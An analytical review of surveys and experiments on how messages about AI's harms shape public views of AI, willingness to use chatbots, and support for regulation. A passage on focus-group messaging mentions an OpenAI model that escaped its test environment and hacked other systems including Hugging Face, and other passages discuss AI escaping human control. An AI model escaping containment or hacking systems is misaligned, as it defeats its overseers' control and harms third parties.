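A harm message matters for uptake only if it changes what people think of AI overall, and the overall value rating gives some idea of how risk and benefit contribute to that. Across the German public, value had a correlation of −0.749 with risk and +0.869 with benefit. (The preprint's table prints −0.711 for risk, but −0.749 is consistent with the finding in the paper on experts that risk and benefit together explain 82% of the differences in value.)

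Because risk and benefit go together, part of the −0.749 reflects benefit. To separate the two, statisticians calculate a standardised weight for each. The weight for risk is the difference in value, in standard deviations, between people who differ by one standard deviation in perceived risk but see the same benefit. It follows from the three correlations:

Weight of risk = (−0.749 − (−0.639 × 0.869)) ÷ (1 − 0.639²) ≈ −0.33

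Weight of benefit = (0.869 − (−0.639 × −0.749)) ÷ (1 − 0.639²) ≈ +0.66

The association between risk and value, −0.749, has two parts. The direct part is the weight of risk, −0.33. The other part, −0.639 × 0.66 or about −0.42, comes from people who see more risk also seeing less benefit. This second part makes up more than half of the association.

| | Public (1,100) | AI researchers (119) |
|---|---|---|
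| Correlation of risk and benefit | −0.639 | −0.295 |
| Correlation of risk and value | −0.749 | −0.418 |
| Correlation of benefit and value | +0.869 | +0.712 |
| Weight of risk | −0.33 | −0.23 |
| Weight of benefit | +0.66 | +0.64 |
| Part of the risk–value correlation that runs through benefit | −0.42 | −0.19 |

Perceived benefit had about the same weight in both groups, at least twice that of perceived risk. The groups differed mainly in how strongly perceived risk was related to perceived benefit. If the weights were causal effects, a harm message that raised perceived risk by one standard deviation without changing perceived benefit would lower the public's overall view of AI by a third of a standard deviation. If perceived benefit also fell by as much as the differences between people suggest, the drop would be three quarters of a standard deviation.

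However, the weights do not show causes, and "runs through benefit" describes only the arithmetic. The same three correlations would appear if seeing a danger made people see less benefit, if seeing less benefit made them notice dangers, or if both ratings came from one overall feeling.

The correlations give some support to the last of these. If a single feeling produced all three ratings, and the value rating captured it almost perfectly, the correlation between risk and benefit should about equal the product of their correlations with value. For the public, the product is −0.651 and the measured correlation is −0.639. For the researchers, the figures are −0.298 and −0.295. Among people who gave the same overall value rating, then, there was practically no link between how risky and how useful they found AI. The affect heuristic would predict this, but the same pattern could also arise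 if people reported a net verdict whatever the question, or ticked the same side of every scale.

If the link does come entirely from an overall feeling, the −0.42 doesn't show what effect a harm message would have if it left that feeling unchanged. Brauner and colleagues go further than their data allow when they call the inverse relation a cognitive bias that leads people to play down the benefits of risky technologies. A survey can't distinguish someone with this bias from someone who considered risks and benefits separately and judged the risks high and the benefits low. In the later paper they say only that the relation may reflect a wish for consistent judgements.

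Judging the overall value of AI is also different from using it. The question asked people to assume that a development had happened and to say whether they would find it positive or negative. Most people will never choose whether to use an AI that determines warfare or conducts diplomacy. Flanders and Nungsari (2026) make the same distinction in *Conditional Values*, which analyses the World Values Survey. The survey asked 40,960 people in 24 country samples whether AI is good or bad for humanity. They argue that the answers are judgements about society, not adoption behaviour. The strongest predictor of a favourable answer was optimism about science and technology in general, and people without that optimism can still use a chatbot to write letters.

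### Hopeful and worried at once

Surveys that ask about hope and worry separately find that many people feel both, although a correlation of −0.639 might suggest that the public divides into enthusiasts and sceptics. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 British adults in December 2025 whether they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and whether they felt worried about the potential risks. They found that 77.3% felt enthusiastic and 69.6% felt worried. Since these shares add up to 146.9%, at least 46.9% of the participants must have felt both.

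This is compatible with an inverse relation, because a correlation depends on how people compare with one another, not on how many score above some point on a scale. The table below uses rounded British totals and invented figures for the four groups.

| Of every 100 people | Worried | Not worried | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| Not enthusiastic | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

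Half of these people are both enthusiastic and worried. Enthusiasts are less likely than the others to be worried (65% against 87%), so the correlation between enthusiasm and worry is negative, at −0.20. So many people are enthusiastic, and so many are worried, that many must be both. The correlation between the two yes-or-no answers therefore could not be more negative than about −0.36. Finer scales can show a stronger relation because they also separate mild worry from severe worry.

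Enock and Margetts report signs of an inverse relation. Compared with other people, those who used chatbots at least weekly had about 6.8 times the odds of being enthusiastic and about a third of the odds of being worried. Men and people on the political right were also more enthusiastic and less worried than others. Group differences like these produce a negative correlation between enthusiasm and worry. Age did not follow the pattern, as older people were less worried but no more enthusiastic.

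International surveys also find that hope and worry about AI coexist. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes a poll that the research company Ipsos carried out in 30 countries in spring 2025. In that poll, 59% said that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier. The share who said such products made them nervous also rose over that year, to 52%. A year later, Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reported that almost equal numbers of people were excited and nervous, and that many were both.

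Stanford HAI concludes that excitement and nervousness about AI do not align closely across countries. North American and European countries generally combine low excitement with high nervousness, and China and Indonesia combine the highest excitement with nervousness below 50%. But in India both feelings rose between 2024 and 2025. Nervousness rose by 14 percentage points, the largest increase anywhere, and excitement rose by 2. The Indian figures are weak evidence about the effect of harm messages, because Indians may have heard more about both AI's uses and its dangers that year, and a national average doesn't show whether the people who became nervous were the ones who became excited.

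Flanders and Nungsari cite work that reaches a similar conclusion using different methods. Schepman and Rodway developed a questionnaire on general attitudes to AI and found that positive and negative attitudes could coexist, and that one was not simply the reverse of the other. Shum and Lau sorted people into types by their answers and found that many were neither clear enthusiasts nor outright sceptics.

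### What the question asks about

The same population can look enthusiastic or wary depending on the question. In Britain, 77% of Enock and Margetts's participants were enthusiastic and 70% were worried, whereas Ipsos' *The British reserve* found that only 29% of Britons were excited by products and services using AI and 62% were nervous. The two surveys differ almost entirely in the positive answers.

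Part of the gap comes from the wording. Enock and Margetts asked about *possible* benefits and *potential* risks, and few people would deny that a chatbot could have some of each. Their four-step scale had no middle option, so undecided people had to lean one way. Saying that existing products are exciting is a stronger claim. People also have different things in mind when they answer. A chatbot is a tool they can try, while "products and services using AI" could include automated customer service or software that screens job applications.

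The samples also differed. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, and 92.7% of their participants had used a chatbot, compared with 58% of the British public in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite. Regular users were much more positive, so a sample with more of them will look more enthusiastic. The 2025 wave of another British survey, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, asked about perceived benefit and concern instead. It found that 63% of people thought these systems were beneficial and 47% were concerned about their use.

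The German survey asked about AI in general, including future scenarios far from anything people use today. Its statement closest to an ordinary chatbot, about AI as a helper in one's own tasks, scored 29.4 for benefit, among the highest in the survey, and 2.3 for risk, very close to the midpoint. A person might therefore rate AI in general as dangerous and useless but find an assistant useful and not especially risky. A message about the harms of AI in general would have to change that person's view of the assistant before it could put them off using it.

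In a survey in Germany, Brauner and colleagues asked how risky each AI development would be for the participant and how harmful it would be to society. The answers were so similar (a correlation of 0.928) that they dropped the question about society from the analysis. The similarity is surprising, because AI determining warfare and AI writing the news are mainly dangers to society. Participants may have answered both questions from the same general reaction, which would be more likely when two scales appear one after the other. Other surveys find a wide gap between the risk people see for themselves and the risk they see for society.

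Judgements of the risk and benefit of using chatbots for health advice seem to have partly separate sources. In *LLMs for health* (2026), perceived benefit was higher among people who had used chatbots before, had more trust in institutions, or wanted plenty of information about their condition. Perceived risk was higher among people who were more educated, were on the political left, or wanted to question a hospital specialist thoroughly. If one feeling about chatbots drove both ratings, the characteristics that went with more benefit should mostly have gone with less risk. These results do not include the correlation between the two ratings, which could still be negative, but they suggest that people think about the dangers and advantages of a specific use more separately than those of AI as a whole.

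## The view that messages about AI's harms lower use

On this view, messages about AI's harms make people see AI as riskier, and therefore as less beneficial, which makes them less willing to use it. Someone who reads that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice would think chatbots less useful in general, and so might not try one for a tax form or a job application.

It is plausible that messages about AI's harms lower its use. In the replication by Efendic and colleagues, texts about high risk lowered perceived benefit. Germans who saw more risk in AI also saw much less benefit in it. Most uses of AI are optional, so even a mild objection can be enough to make someone avoid a chatbot. If people come to feel bad about AI as a whole, a report about one careless company could keep them away from quite different systems that would have helped them.

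### Who says that alarm holds AI back

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, made this kind of argument repeatedly in 2026. He said on the No Priors podcast that "very well-respected people" had "done a lot of damage" with stories about the end of the world, TechSpot reported, though he also thought it too simplistic to dismiss either side entirely. He said the pessimism was "scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer", according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026). In May he told an interviewer that warnings of an AI apocalypse would backfire. For example, he said, the United States would suffer if they persuaded graduates not to become software engineers (Fortune, 2026).

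Neither complaint is about use, since an investor who holds back and a student who chooses another career may both use a chatbot every day. Huang also has an obvious interest, because, as Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out, he can sell more chips the more AI grows and the less governments restrict it. He in turn questions the motives of the chief executives he was criticising, saying that "obviously they're advocating for themselves".

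The American government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July, describes "the limited and slow adoption of AI" as the obstacle to the technology's full potential, in a passage quoted by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. But the plan also tells officials to look for federal regulations that hinder AI innovation and adoption, so it attributes slow adoption at least partly to regulation. Most of the plan is about supporting AI's development, which gave the government its own reason to want wider use.

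Catherine Connelly, a professor of human resources at McMaster University, comes closest to describing the whole chain from messages about harms to lower use. In HR Reporter's *‘Women worry, men adopt’*, she describes women who notice news stories about AI's harms and think "I don't want any part of that". She has no commercial interest in selling chips, and she calls such scepticism "very understandable". But she was commenting on other people's research and describing a likely reaction that she had not measured.

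### What an article does to opinions of AI

There is good experimental evidence that harm messages can change people's opinions of AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) analysed the attitudes of 1,330 American adults in May 2024. These adults were also the control group in an experiment by the same three researchers, and read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Another 877 people read the definition and a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's risks, and 829 read the definition and a similar article on its benefits. The two articles covered the same subjects. For example, the benefits article promised teaching tailored to each student, while the risks article warned that students might no longer learn to write.

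Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The risk article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points, and the benefit article raised them by 0.40. On whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, the risk article lowered the average answer by 0.67 points and the benefit article raised it by 0.24. The researchers report the same two figures for support for developing AI further, so one of the pairs may be a copying mistake. On each of these questions, the risk article had at least twice the effect of the benefit article.

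The length of a message probably matters. In an earlier American experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, a single sentence warned that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. Among people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no such message. Many people learn about AI's harms from headlines, which are closer in length to that sentence than to a 400-word article.

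Three features of the longer experiment limit what it can show about the chain.

- The risk article also argued against AI's benefits, for example in education. It can't show whether news of danger alone makes AI seem less useful, as the texts on nuclear power could.
- Asking whether benefits outweigh risks combines two judgements. A person who now sees more danger and just as much benefit would also give a lower answer.
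- The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. Readers of real news can skim it or skip it, so the same article would probably have less effect outside a survey.

The experiment also did not ask whether people intended to use AI, which is a different matter from supporting its further development.

### Whether risk or benefit predicts willingness

An early study, *Using artificial intelligence (AI)?* by Schwesig, Brich and colleagues (2023), found that people who saw AI applications more as an opportunity than as a risk were more likely to say they would use them. The researchers ran two online experiments with 246 and 495 people, the second group matched to the population in age and gender. Willingness also depended on whether the application was for medicine, transport, media or psychology. Because the study treated risk and opportunity as a single perception,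 its main result does not show which of the two matters more. The researchers called for further work on cause and effect.

*Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) reports that students were least willing to adopt AI in the scenarios they rated riskiest. Autonomous weapons scored 3.45 for risk and 2.95 for willingness, while a scenario about social inequalities scored 2.43 for risk and 3.86 for willingness. Risk appears to matter a great deal here, but the study compares scenarios rather than people, and weapons differ from the other scenarios in much more than risk.

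The study of health chatbots compared different people. In September 2025, 1,388 Dutch adults imagined having a condition such as anaemia or an eating disorder and asking a chatbot about it. They rated the benefits and risks of doing so separately and said how willing they would be to use the chatbot. On average they saw considerable benefit (3.65 on a five-point scale) and considerable risk (3.54), and their intention to use it was slightly below the midpoint (2.79).

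Perceived benefit predicted intention about three times as strongly as perceived risk, with standardised weights of 0.51 and −0.16. The pattern was similar for willingness to share personal information such as medical data, at 0.46 and −0.18. *LLMs for health* suggests that risk may count for less because some of AI's risks do not fall on the user and people may recognise bad advice only after it has done harm.

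This result fits the chain, in which perceived risk works mainly by lowering perceived benefit. But another figure from the same study does not. If people who saw more risk were less willing mainly because they saw less benefit, the link between risk and intention should shrink once the researchers allow for benefit. Instead, it was −0.14 before they did so and −0.16 afterwards. The correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, r, then follows approximately:

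−0.14 ≈ −0.16 + 0.51 × r, so r ≈ +0.04

In this sample, then, there was practically no inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. The estimate is rough because each person judged two scenarios, and this formula, unlike the researchers' model, does not take that into account. The format of the questions may also have hidden a negative correlation. Participants said how far they agreed with statements such as that the chatbot could leak private information or could answer an unlimited number of questions, and people who tend to agree with whatever they read would score high on both scales. Alternatively, these specific questions may draw less on a general feeling about AI than those in the German survey did.

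The chain depends heavily on which correlation is right. The table shows how many standard deviations intention would fall if a message raised perceived risk by one standard deviation and the survey weights were causal effects.

| Correlation between perceived risk and benefit | Direct effect of risk | Effect through benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.64 (Germany, AI in general) | −0.16 | −0.33 | −0.49 |
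| +0.04 (Netherlands, health chatbots) | −0.16 | +0.02 | −0.14 |

On the Dutch five-point scale, the first total is about half a point and the second about a seventh of a point. A harm message would therefore have a large effect on willingness only if it also lowered perceived benefit.

### Whether an article changes the intention to use AI

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, tested the whole chain in two German experiments. They recruited participants for both from an online panel and compared an article stressing risks with one stressing progress. Neither experiment had a group that read a neutral article, so the results can't show how much one version lowered people's opinions and how much the other raised them.

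In the first experiment, 862 people read a news article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The risk version stressed uncertainty, harm and the question of who is accountable. The researchers also varied whether the article described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way. Participants then rated their trust in the chatbot, its usefulness and their intention to use such systems on seven-point scales.

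The progress version increased trust by 0.43 points, usefulness by 0.35 and intention by 0.34, but only the difference in trust remained significant after correction for testing several outcomes. These figures apply only to readers whose article did not describe the chatbot's character, because they were the baseline group. The published coefficients give the differences for the other two groups.

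| Description of the chatbot | Trust | Usefulness | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.43 | +0.35 | +0.34 |
| Human-like | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Machine-like | −0.05 | −0.26 | −0.19 |

The numbers show how much higher (+) or lower (−) readers of the progress version scored than readers of the risk version. Averaged over the three descriptions, the difference in intention is only about 0.06 points. Silva Luna and colleagues report in their abstract that the progress version increased trust in AI, but they don't mention this restriction there. They think a description of the chatbot as precise or empathetic may have reassured people who had read about risks. If so, a few words about how a system behaves can remove the effect of a risk article on willingness to use it. But each combination of article and description had only about 144 readers, so the pattern needs confirming.

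In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages, again in a risk or a progress version, and then chatted with a bot about brain–computer interfaces. The version they read made no reliable difference to their intention to use such chatbots (0.14 points higher with the progress version, confidence interval −0.15 to +0.44). The risk version made people more afraid, and more fearful people were less keen on the chatbot, but this indirect effect was small, at about 0.06 points of intention. In the first experiment, neither fear nor hope explained the article's effect.

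The researchers excluded people who sent the chatbot no message, which could also have hidden an effect of the risk article. Those people would include anyone the article had scared out of chatting, and refusing to chat is the clearest sign of lower uptake this experiment could have produced. But the remaining groups did not differ significantly in size, so the article probably did not drive many people away.

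The article seemed to have less influence in the second experiment, possibly because participants had tried a chatbot for themselves. But the article was also about a different subject, and so were the questions, since the second group was judging a bot that had just explained brain–computer interfaces to them. In both experiments, participants' existing attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and use of it predicted intention far better than the article did. A one-point difference in an index combining the three went with a difference of 1.01 points in intention in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second.

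### What people do

There is less evidence about use itself. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, analysed 9,172 responses to a British government survey from 2023 and 2024. In the survey, 15.5% of women and 20.9% of men said they used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was 16.8 percentage points among people who thought AI a risk to mental health, compared with 5.3 overall. Worry about AI's effects on society also helped to predict use, more so for women than for men. The researchers matched 18- to 35-year-olds surveyed in 2023 with others surveyed in 2024 who were similar in age, gender, education and occupation. Among pairs in which the woman surveyed in 2024 was more optimistic about AI's effect on society than her 2023 match, 34% of the 2024 women used AI frequently, against 14% of the 2023 women.

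This supports the view for women, but the gaps are easy to misread, because a gap between men and women can widen when worried women use AI less or when worried men use it more. Among people who saw AI as a risk both to mental health and to data privacy, the gap was 38.9 points, so at least 38.9% of the men in that group must have been frequent users, nearly twice the rate for men overall. These men may have been younger than average, and the group may have been small, but many of them used AI frequently despite their worry.

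Stephany and Duszynski say that their results do not show causation, and the influence may run in the opposite direction. Palm and colleagues found that experience with a system such as ChatGPT was one of the main correlates of how worried Americans were about AI. People may become less worried by using AI, or less inclined to notice its harms once they depend on it. Stephany and Duszynski also object to treating women's lower use as a mistake to correct, because they think it may be a reasonable response to harms that nobody has yet dealt with.

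In an experiment on energy labels, *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), 365 British adults made a real choice between two chatbots, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Among people who saw only the stars, 4.7% chose the weaker chatbot. Among those who also saw an energy label like the ones on fridges, which graded the stronger chatbot F and the weaker one B, 39.3% chose the weaker one. Information about a harm therefore changed people's choices, even though the harm fell mostly on others and avoiding it seemed to mean using a worse tool.

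This is strong evidence that harm information can move people from one AI system to another, but weak evidence that it moves them away from AI. The participants could choose a cleaner chatbot, whereas a story about chatbots in general gives readers no cleaner alternative. The label also compared two products at the moment of choice, which makes it more direct than a news report read a week earlier. People who chose the efficient chatbot sent about as many prompts as the others (a median of 4.5 against 4), but the study was so small that it could detect only a large difference. Klesel and Messer also made that comparison only among people who had seen the label, so it can't show whether the label reduced use.

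People who chose the efficient chatbot were less satisfied than those who chose the other one (5.33 against 6.00), although both chatbots ran on the same model. The researchers attribute this to the lower expectations set by the efficient chatbot's three-star rating. Because people chose their own chatbot, the gap might also reflect differences between the two groups. If low expectations make a tool seem worse in use, a harm message that lowers expectations could reduce later use even among people who try AI, but the experiment ended too soon to test this.

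Messages about energy can sometimes have some effect without a label. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested positive and negative accounts of AI's environmental effects on 2,142 Americans, but measured intentions rather than recorded behaviour. An energy label is also a milder message than news that a chatbot has leaked private conversations or harmed someone's mental health, so it may be a poor guide to how people respond to such news.

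### Minutes after reading

Most of this evidence has the same weakness. The American and German participants gave their answers within minutes of reading, and people's intentions often differ from what they do. An article is unusually easy to remember just after reading it. By the next day, the reader may have read several other things about AI, some of them favourable, and a colleague may have shown them how to use it.

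People who hold this view can reply that first impressions matter most for those who have never used AI. A regular user who reads about a chatbot's errors can compare the report with their own experience, and will probably keep using the chatbot if it works. Someone who has never tried one can't make that comparison, and if the report puts them off, they never get the experience that might have corrected their impression.

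The reply also explains why a small effect on intentions might matter. Suppose the intentions of 1,000 non-users follow a bell curve, and only people more than one standard deviation above the average go on to try AI. About 159 people would start. If harm messages lowered everyone's intention by a fifth of a standard deviation, about 115 would start, a drop of more than a quarter. An experiment with 150 people in each group would probably miss a shift that small. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the shift lasts until people would have started. If it faded within a month, most of the 44 people who were put off would start later.

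The Dutch study gives the reply some support. Of its participants, 28.0% had heard of AI chatbots but not used them, and 10.6% had never heard of them. Both groups had lower intentions to use a chatbot for health questions than people who had used one, even after controlling for their ratings of risk and benefit. But in the German experiments, people with less knowledge and experience of AI did not reliably respond more strongly to the articles. If harm messages do affect non-users more, it is probably because non-users still have to decide whether to use AI, not because they are easier to persuade.

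Fear also seems to be a minor reason why the Dutch non-users avoid chatbots. They saw less benefit in chatbots than users did, by about 0.4 standard deviations, but their perceived risk was not significantly different. A harm message that only made them more afraid would not change their main reason for staying away. News about AI's harms could still have contributed to their low opinion of its benefits years earlier, and this can't be ruled out because people were surveyed only once.

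## What harm messages do to support for safeguards

Harm messages increase support for safeguards, and this has to be weighed against any reduction in AI use. Brodeur and colleagues studied both effects in one preregistered experiment, but they asked people only about their expected use.

### A message about electricity

The study recruited its American sample through Prolific in 2025 and divided it at random into five groups of about 430. Two groups read a short text about AI's electricity use, including the claim that adding AI to every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses in a year. Two other groups read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by far more alongside good policy. In each pair, one text cited a scientist and the other a news article. The fifth group read nothing. Everyone then answered on scales from −100 to +100.

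The table shows the average answer of people who read nothing, and how much the readers of each kind of text differed from them after adjustment for age, previous AI use and other characteristics. "Ns" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Question | Read nothing | Negative text | Positive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI good for the environment? | 8.5 | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| Is AI good for humanity? | 32.8 | −10.5 | +1.8 (ns) |
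| Should AI companies face stricter environmental rules? | 41.7 | +5.4 (borderline) | −4.2 (ns) |
| Should government subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling? | 6.7 | −6.3 | +15.4 |
| Preference for an AI-enabled thermostat over an ordinary one | −19.6 | +2.3 (ns) | +11.2 |
| Expected change in own chatbot use over six months | 25.9 | −9.3 | −0.6 (ns) |

The evidence that the negative texts raised support for stricter rules is borderline. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted a rise in advance, so they used a one-sided test, on which the result was significant (p = 0.027). A two-sided test gives p = 0.053. Without the adjustment for people's characteristics, the rise was 4.9 points and not significant on either test. They also write in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but that fall was not significant even on the one-sided test (p = 0.069). The evidence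 for the 9.7-point gap between readers of the negative and positive texts is much stronger.

Brodeur and colleagues conclude that "optimism sells, but pessimism does not deter adoption". Their abstract reports that positive messages made AI-enabled appliances more attractive, but does not mention the effect of negative messages. The negative texts had no significant effect on preferences for any of the four appliances. Readers moved 2.3 points towards the AI-enabled thermostat, and 1.0, 4.2 and 6.9 points away from the AI-enabled security camera, fridge and washing machine, respectively.

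The study's own chatbot figures contradict the second half of that conclusion. People who read a negative text lowered their expected chatbot use by 9.3 points. This was one of the clearest results in the study (p < 0.0001), but the abstract omits it. The negative texts named ChatGPT and did not mention household appliances, which may be why they affected expected use of chatbots but not appliances. But the positive texts made people without a paid chatbot subscription more inclined to buy one, by 8.0 points, even though those texts were about buildings.

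Answers to some questions vary more than others, so effects are compared here in standard deviations, estimated from the published standard errors. The negative texts raised support for regulation by about a tenth of a standard deviation and lowered expected chatbot use by a fifth to a quarter, so the effect on intended use was roughly twice as large. People who read nothing expected to use chatbots considerably more over the next six months. Those who read a negative text still expected an increase on average, though a smaller one, at about 17 points above "no change".

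Messages about electricity use may also be a special case, because someone who dislikes how much power AI consumes can send fewer prompts. Refusing to use a chatbot does little to stop a terrorist from using one, and it may not protect anyone's job. Messages about terrorism or job loss might therefore reduce intended use less for the same gain in support, but none of the researchers who tested how such messages affect support for rules also reported their effect on use.

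### Stories of catastrophe

Some critics say that warnings about existential risk, the possibility that AI escapes human control and destroys humanity, distract people from harm AI is already doing. If so, these warnings could weaken support for rules against biased software or fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines with their opening lines about catastrophe, another read five about present harms, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read none.

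The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. People in every group in that experiment thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

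Concern about present harms did not fall in any consistent way. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms (by 0.18 points). In the second, readers' ratings of how much present harms would matter if they happened were 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. The third and largest experiment showed no such drop (+0.11). Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so we should expect a few chance results in either direction.

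In some of the experiments, the researchers offered participants a petition for responsible AI development, and in the second they asked about support for AI governance. The article reports results only for beliefs about what AI can do, how likely it is and how much it would matter. It is therefore good evidence that catastrophe stories don't reduce other worries, but not that they increase support for rules.

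In a more recent experiment, articles about catastrophe again changed readers' views of AI, and the change was substantial. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms, one of which compared AI's possible power to that of nuclear weapons. The researchers included this group mainly to check that one reading session could change anyone's mind. With the other 718 participants, they tested their main question, whether it matters if a text describes AI in human terms, for example as "thinking". This made little or no difference. What a message says about danger therefore seems to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms. The participants were unusually attentive, since the researchers paid them $16.50 each and removed anyone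 who failed a comprehension test. The questions did not cover support for regulation or use of AI.

### Fear and hope

Harm messages can also differ in tone. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment from Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford, in which 1,200 Americans read one of three articles or none. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The first covered only the risks, the second stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

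The fear article raised perceived risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers rated the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, who read nothing. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to rate the risk extremely low.

The ranking was different for support for safeguards. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support significantly. The hope article had the highest average, but the differences between the articles were not significant. Her data are therefore too weak to support the conclusion, in an automatic summary of her EA Forum post, that hopeful appeals win more support for regulation. Her post does not give the size of the increases, so we can't compare them with the effect of the electricity texts.

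Fear had more effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. The fear article raised it the most, and readers who felt hopeful were less likely to want a pause. This makes sense, because someone who has just read that researchers are making progress on safety has less reason to want them to stop. Fearful and hopeful readers could both want an agency that approves AI systems. So a message's tone may affect which safeguard people want as well as how strongly they want one.

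Roniger also examined why the articles worked. Readers who felt more fear were more supportive of regulation, but so were those who thought regulation would be effective, and belief in its effectiveness seems to have mattered more. The hope article did well partly because its readers thought regulation would work and found the article more credible. These explanations are less certain than the differences between the groups, because she assigned the articles at random but not the emotions. People who were already worried about AI probably felt more fear whatever they read.

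She acknowledges other weaknesses. She wrote the articles herself, they differed in more than tone, and she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Lightspeed Grants helped pay for the study.

### Jobs, children and bias

Some campaigners doubt that talk of catastrophe is the best way to win support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to dangers they can relate to their own lives. Most of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation or the Centre for Future Generations, and they say they want to mobilise the public to demand action on AI.

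An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four messages. This method forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they may rate every message highly. Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last.

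This ranking does not measure the messages' effect on support, because there was no control group and the researchers did not measure anyone's view of regulation before or after. The message ranked last could still raise support, as the articles about catastrophe did in Roniger's experiment, and the one ranked first might not. People also do not always know what persuades them. With only three messages per theme, the wording of one can lower a whole theme's average. Leaving out one low-scoring message, written in the voice of a disappointed user, raised the mental health theme's average to zero, the middle of the scale.

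In focus groups, the same researchers found a problem with the theme that had done best. People cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who responds this way might use AI more to keep up, without asking for any rules. More encouragingly for campaigners, an experiment by Heinrich and Witko found that describing AI as a replacement for workers raised support for regulation, but only among people who knew more about technology.

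*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held by the messaging firm Engagious in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women registered their reactions to messages about AI risk. The story that won support for safeguards in all four groups began with present problems, such as jobs, privacy and harm to children. It then described the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. If that result holds up, catastrophe may work better as an ending than as an opening. But focus groups are small, and no comparison group heard the parts in another order.

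The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that advises advocates on how to present social issues, recommends steering people away from thoughts of catastrophe. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), it advises advocates to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and to add that AI is not conscious. In focus groups and interviews, this seemed to reassure people who had thought AI might one day take over. The institute welcomes that reassurance because people who think of AI as something humans design and control can then discuss who controls it and whom it harms. Campaigners worried about human extinction would probably not want people to be reassured about a takeover.

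In the underlying experiments, run in three rounds between July 2022 and March 2023, 7,867 American adults either read a short message for at least 30 seconds or read nothing. Most of the messages were about bias in AI, and many called for stricter rules. One said, for example, that AI is only as good as its data, that biased data can do real harm, and that the public should demand limits on the data companies use.

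FrameWorks Institute researchers asked about support for specific policies, such as letting citizens sue companies whose AI causes harm, but the graphs the institute published to support its recommendations show only changes in understanding. Messages about biased data changed agreement with statements such as "biased AI causes harm" by about 3% to 7% compared with reading nothing. Explaining how many people are involved in building AI reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans by 4% to 6%. The institute would probably have published a graph if the messages had clearly raised support for policies, so the effect was probably small or absent. Much of the testing took place before most people had used a chatbot, so the results may be out of date.

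### Does seeing more risk mean wanting more rules?

The reasoning behind harm messages is that people who see more danger will want more protection, and in surveys they do. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey, run from May to July 2023, of 1,099 American adults whose makeup matched the national population. It measured perceived risk by averaging answers to four questions, on human extinction and on harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations. People who saw more risk were much more likely to support slowing down AI development (a correlation of 0.60) and banning some advanced kinds of AI (0.64).

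Much of this remained after the researchers controlled for demographics and for trust in government, AI companies and AI itself. With those controls, perceived risk had a standardised weight of 0.49 in predicting support for slowing AI down and 0.59 for bans, by far the largest in the model.

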